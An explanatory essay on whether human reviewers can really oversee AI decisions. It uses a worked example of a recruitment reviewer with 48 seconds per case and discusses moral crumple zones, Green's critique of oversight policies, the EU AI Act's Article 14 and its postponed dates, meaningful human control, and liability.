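Suppose a reviewer has to approve 600 AI decisions on applications in an eight-hour shift. Without breaks, she has 48 seconds for each. A proper check means reading the application, which takes five minutes, so she could properly check 96 decisions in the shift, and checking all 600 would take 50 hours. If 2% of the AI's decisions are wrong, the 600 contain 12 errors, and a random 96 would include about two of them. If she skims all 600 instead and notices a quarter of the errors, she stops three, and the other nine go out under her name.

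Skimming can also introduce errors. If she wrongly overturns 1% of the 588 correct decisions, she adds about six errors to the nine she missed. The firm then makes 15 errors a day instead of the 12 it would have made without her. A manager who looks only at her accuracy will learn little, since she is right 97.5% of the time and someone who approved everything unread would be right 98% of the time.

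If a rejected applicant sues, the record will show that a trained employee approved the decision. If the firm blames her but keeps the same system and quota, she is a moral crumple zone, though her excuse would be weaker if she had neglected her work.

The figures are invented, but the time pressure is real. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, told the *Financial Times* that human overseers are often on a tight schedule with many cases to review, according to Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*

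Giving reviewers more time would not expose every error. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that chose patients for extra care, using their past healthcare costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Someone reviewing one patient at a time would probably have seen a plausible score and missed the pattern.

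### Lessons from earlier disasters

Kroll and colleagues argue that the AI industry is repeating patterns that researchers have already found behind industrial disasters. (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy, and the title plays on *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about car safety.) They list six lessons that the industry has not learned:

- Organisations underestimate risk. AI developers treat good benchmark scores as proof of safety, whatever the system's use.
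- Incentives favour growth over safety, and safety reviewers often cannot veto a release.
- Permanent haste uses up safety margins, as it did before Chernobyl.
- Staff learn to keep bad news to themselves, or managers sideline it.
- Safe components do not guarantee a safe system.
- Organisations push difficult decisions, and the blame for them, down to operators and users.

A nurse who works with a medical chatbot can become a moral crumple zone. If the chatbot recommends a harmful medicine, the hospital may blame the nurse for not catching the mistake, while the chatbot's supplier denies responsibility for the consequences. Factory owners and machine designers similarly once blamed injuries on careless workers. By 1915, a safety writer was recommending machines that would not run until the worker had taken the necessary precaution.

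The comparison is persuasive about monitoring, because Bainbridge's explanation of why people monitor badly applies to AI decisions on a screen as well as to a chemical plant. It is weaker evidence about blame, because Kroll and colleagues chose well-known disasters and did not look for hasty, secretive organisations that avoided disaster. They also call the safety driver in Tempe a moral crumple zone whether or not she could have helped prevent the crash, which makes the label too easy to apply.

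### Green's critique of oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies and finds two flaws. The evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. The policies also make faulty algorithms easier to adopt, because an agency can promise that a human will catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, blame shifts to frontline staff. In Green's example, officials blamed poor police work for a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false face-recognition match.

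Green doubts that better training or clearer explanations would solve the problem, and proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports any human oversight the agency plans to rely on. The public would then review the agency's case. Under such a rule, the recruitment firm would have had to test its reviewer before counting her as a safeguard.

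This moves the burden of proof to the blunt end while people can still change the design. But Green wrote about governments, and a private firm has no obvious equivalent of public approval. An agency that wants an algorithm would also write its own justification for it. Green does not recommend simply removing human oversight.

### What Article 14 requires, and when

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used to screen job applicants and score credit. Under the European Union's *Article 14*, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

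- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system so that it stops safely.

When a system identifies people from biometric data such as faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities if it seems disproportionate, so the rule might not prevent an arrest like the one in Detroit. Data Protection Report (2026) notes that organisations that use high-risk systems also have duties, including providing competent overseers.

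As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
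| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

In the preamble to the new law, the European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards, guidance and national authorities. A system on the market before the rules apply to it can generally stay on sale without meeting them, provided its design does not change. Aircraft fall under separate legislation, and the Commission only has to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

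Article 14 improves on a policy that only puts a person in the loop, because it requires the provider to make oversight possible. But it does not set a minimum time for each decision or a share of errors that overseers must catch. The recruitment firm's reviewer could have training, an override button and a stop button, and still have only 48 seconds. A regulator could argue that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" at that speed, but the article does not define the word. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

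### Testing the person and the machine together

Regulators could answer Elish's objection to how they certify autopilots by certifying the person and the machine together. The American reforms after the 737 MAX crashes moved towards this by requiring the FAA to validate assumptions about pilots.

For the recruitment system, a tester would give ordinary reviewers the real quota, include some decisions known to be wrong, and compare the final results with the AI's own. This would have exposed the 15 errors, which testing the AI or interviewing the reviewer would not. It would also show whether the reviewer and the AI do better together than either does alone, which Gaube and colleagues call synergy.

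However, the result holds only for the workload and software tested. The firm could raise the quota a week later, or the supplier could update the model. Reviewers may also concentrate harder when they know they are being tested. The firm would need to repeat the test during normal work, which costs money, so a one-off certificate is less useful for AI than for an aircraft.

### Meaningful human control

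The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, which Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, explain:

- Tracking: the system's behaviour depends on the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so it would behave differently if their reasons were different.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it.

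Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later distinguished immediate reasons, such as needing to brake for a pedestrian, from more distant ones, such as wanting to arrive safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car could respond well to every immediate reason and still drive in a way its owner would reject.

On Lion Air 610, MCAS failed the tracking condition because it served neither the pilots' reasons nor Boeing's reason for installing it. The pilots did not know of MCAS, so they could not meet the tracing condition, and one would have to look inside Boeing for someone who understood the system. The approach is attractive mainly because it can lead to a designer or manager as easily as to an operator.

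The conditions don't specify whose reasons count. The recruitment firm may want to fill posts cheaply, while applicants want their applications read fairly. The tracing condition also requires only one suitable person, so the firm could train its reviewer, name her as that person and declare the condition met.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, are even harder to oversee. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. Approving each message would defeat the purpose of using an agent, and a later review of the overall pattern might come too late. They recommend that she decide in advance what rules and values the agent should follow and when it should ask her, then inspect its records and revise the rules.

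If an AI agent does harm, Baum and colleagues hold that the person who set its rules must answer for it even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. This "strict moral answerability" ensures that someone has to explain what happened. But if she cannot predict how the agent will apply her rules, she may become another moral crumple zone. Baum and colleagues recognise that she may only seem to be in control, so they assign responsibility to different parties depending on whether the failure was in writing the rules, translating them for the agent, following them or inspecting the results.

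### Records of what the overseer could see

Investigators could not establish what speed the flying pilot of Air France 447 saw on his display, but an AI system could easily record what its human reviewer sees. For each decision, it could store what was on the screen, any warnings, how long the reviewer had and how many decisions were waiting. An investigator could then ask whether a comparable person would have noticed the error.

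A record of only the reviewer's actions could make her easier to blame, since it would document her lapses to the second but omit the manager who set the quota. Kroll and colleagues favour traceability, which connects a system's behaviour to decisions in its development, management and operation. A traceable record would include the manager's decision about the quota as well as the reviewer's click.

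Logs can also give a false impression of care. Kroll and colleagues warn that documentation can turn into "expensive but meaningless rituals", and Longo warns that audit trails may show control only on paper. An auditor who saw 600 approvals, each with a name and a time, might be reassured until they worked out how little time was spent on each decision. The AI Act will require automatic logging, but FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists this among the postponed duties.

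### Liability that follows control

Lawmakers could also assign liability according to who could have prevented the harm. The recruitment firm chose the quota and the supplier chose what the screen shows, but the reviewer could choose only how to spend her 48 seconds. Having to pay for the errors would give the firm a reason to lower the quota, rather than blame the reviewer, replace her and keep the quota as it is.

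Matching responsibility to control is difficult because control is hard to measure and easy to fake. A rule based on formal powers would encourage companies to give those powers to operators, even if the operators couldn't use them in practice. Adding a stop button to the reviewer's screen would increase her share of the liability even if she would be fired for using it. Tesla's proposed turn-signal click could have had a similar effect. Courts would need to ask what control a person could actually use, and whether that person wasted an earlier chance to prevent the harm.

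Heavier liability could also discourage useful systems. If human recruiters working alone had made 30 errors in every 600 decisions, applicants would be better off with the AI and its hurried reviewer, who together made 15.

### The case for a named person

An imperfect overseer can still prevent a lot of harm. If the reviewer stopped three errors a day without adding any, she would spare about 750 applicants in a 250-day working year. An attentive safety driver would probably have helped in Tempe, and the evening crew of the Lion Air aircraft stopped MCAS. Gaube and colleagues describe human oversight as an increasingly important and "perhaps final" safeguard. In some settings, it may be the only check on mistakes the designers did not foresee.

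People who have suffered harm also need someone who must answer to them. Elish accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable, because machines cannot be held to account in ways that serve justice. A rejected applicant can argue with a person and ask them for reasons. Instead of the reviewer, the firm could name the manager who chose the system and the quota, because the manager can do more about the next applicant's case. Faas and colleagues' drone experiment suggests that an overseer left with only one option may not feel responsible anyway.

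### Signs that an oversight role is real

Four kinds of evidence would help to distinguish a working safeguard from a name on a form:

| Requirement | Evidence to look for | The recruitment reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long a proper check takes, and how long the overseer has | Needs five minutes, has 48 seconds |
| Information | Whether the overseer sees enough to disagree with the AI | Has the application, but no time to read it |
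| Authority to stop | Past occasions when overseers halted the system, and what happened to them | Can overturn a decision, but risks her job by halting the system |
| Errors caught | The share of errors caught, and of correct outputs wrongly overturned | Catches 25%, wrongly overturns 1% |

A quick trial is not enough to measure what share of errors a reviewer catches. If a tester plants 20 errors and the reviewer catches five, her true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 49%. With 200 planted errors and 50 caught, the range narrows to between 19% and 32%.

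Authority to stop a system depends on what managers have agreed to beforehand. Kroll and colleagues point to reliability teams at large technology companies, which set an "error budget" for how much failure is acceptable. If a service exceeds that limit, the company can delay new launches, and managers who override the delay must justify doing so. The recruitment firm could similarly agree to pause its AI whenever the share of planted errors that are caught falls below a set figure.

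The firm could also redesign the job. If it sent the reviewer only the AI's 96 least certain decisions, and these contained half the errors, she would have five minutes for each and could stop up to six errors, twice as many as before. The other six would go out without her name on them, as a risk the firm had chosen to take.
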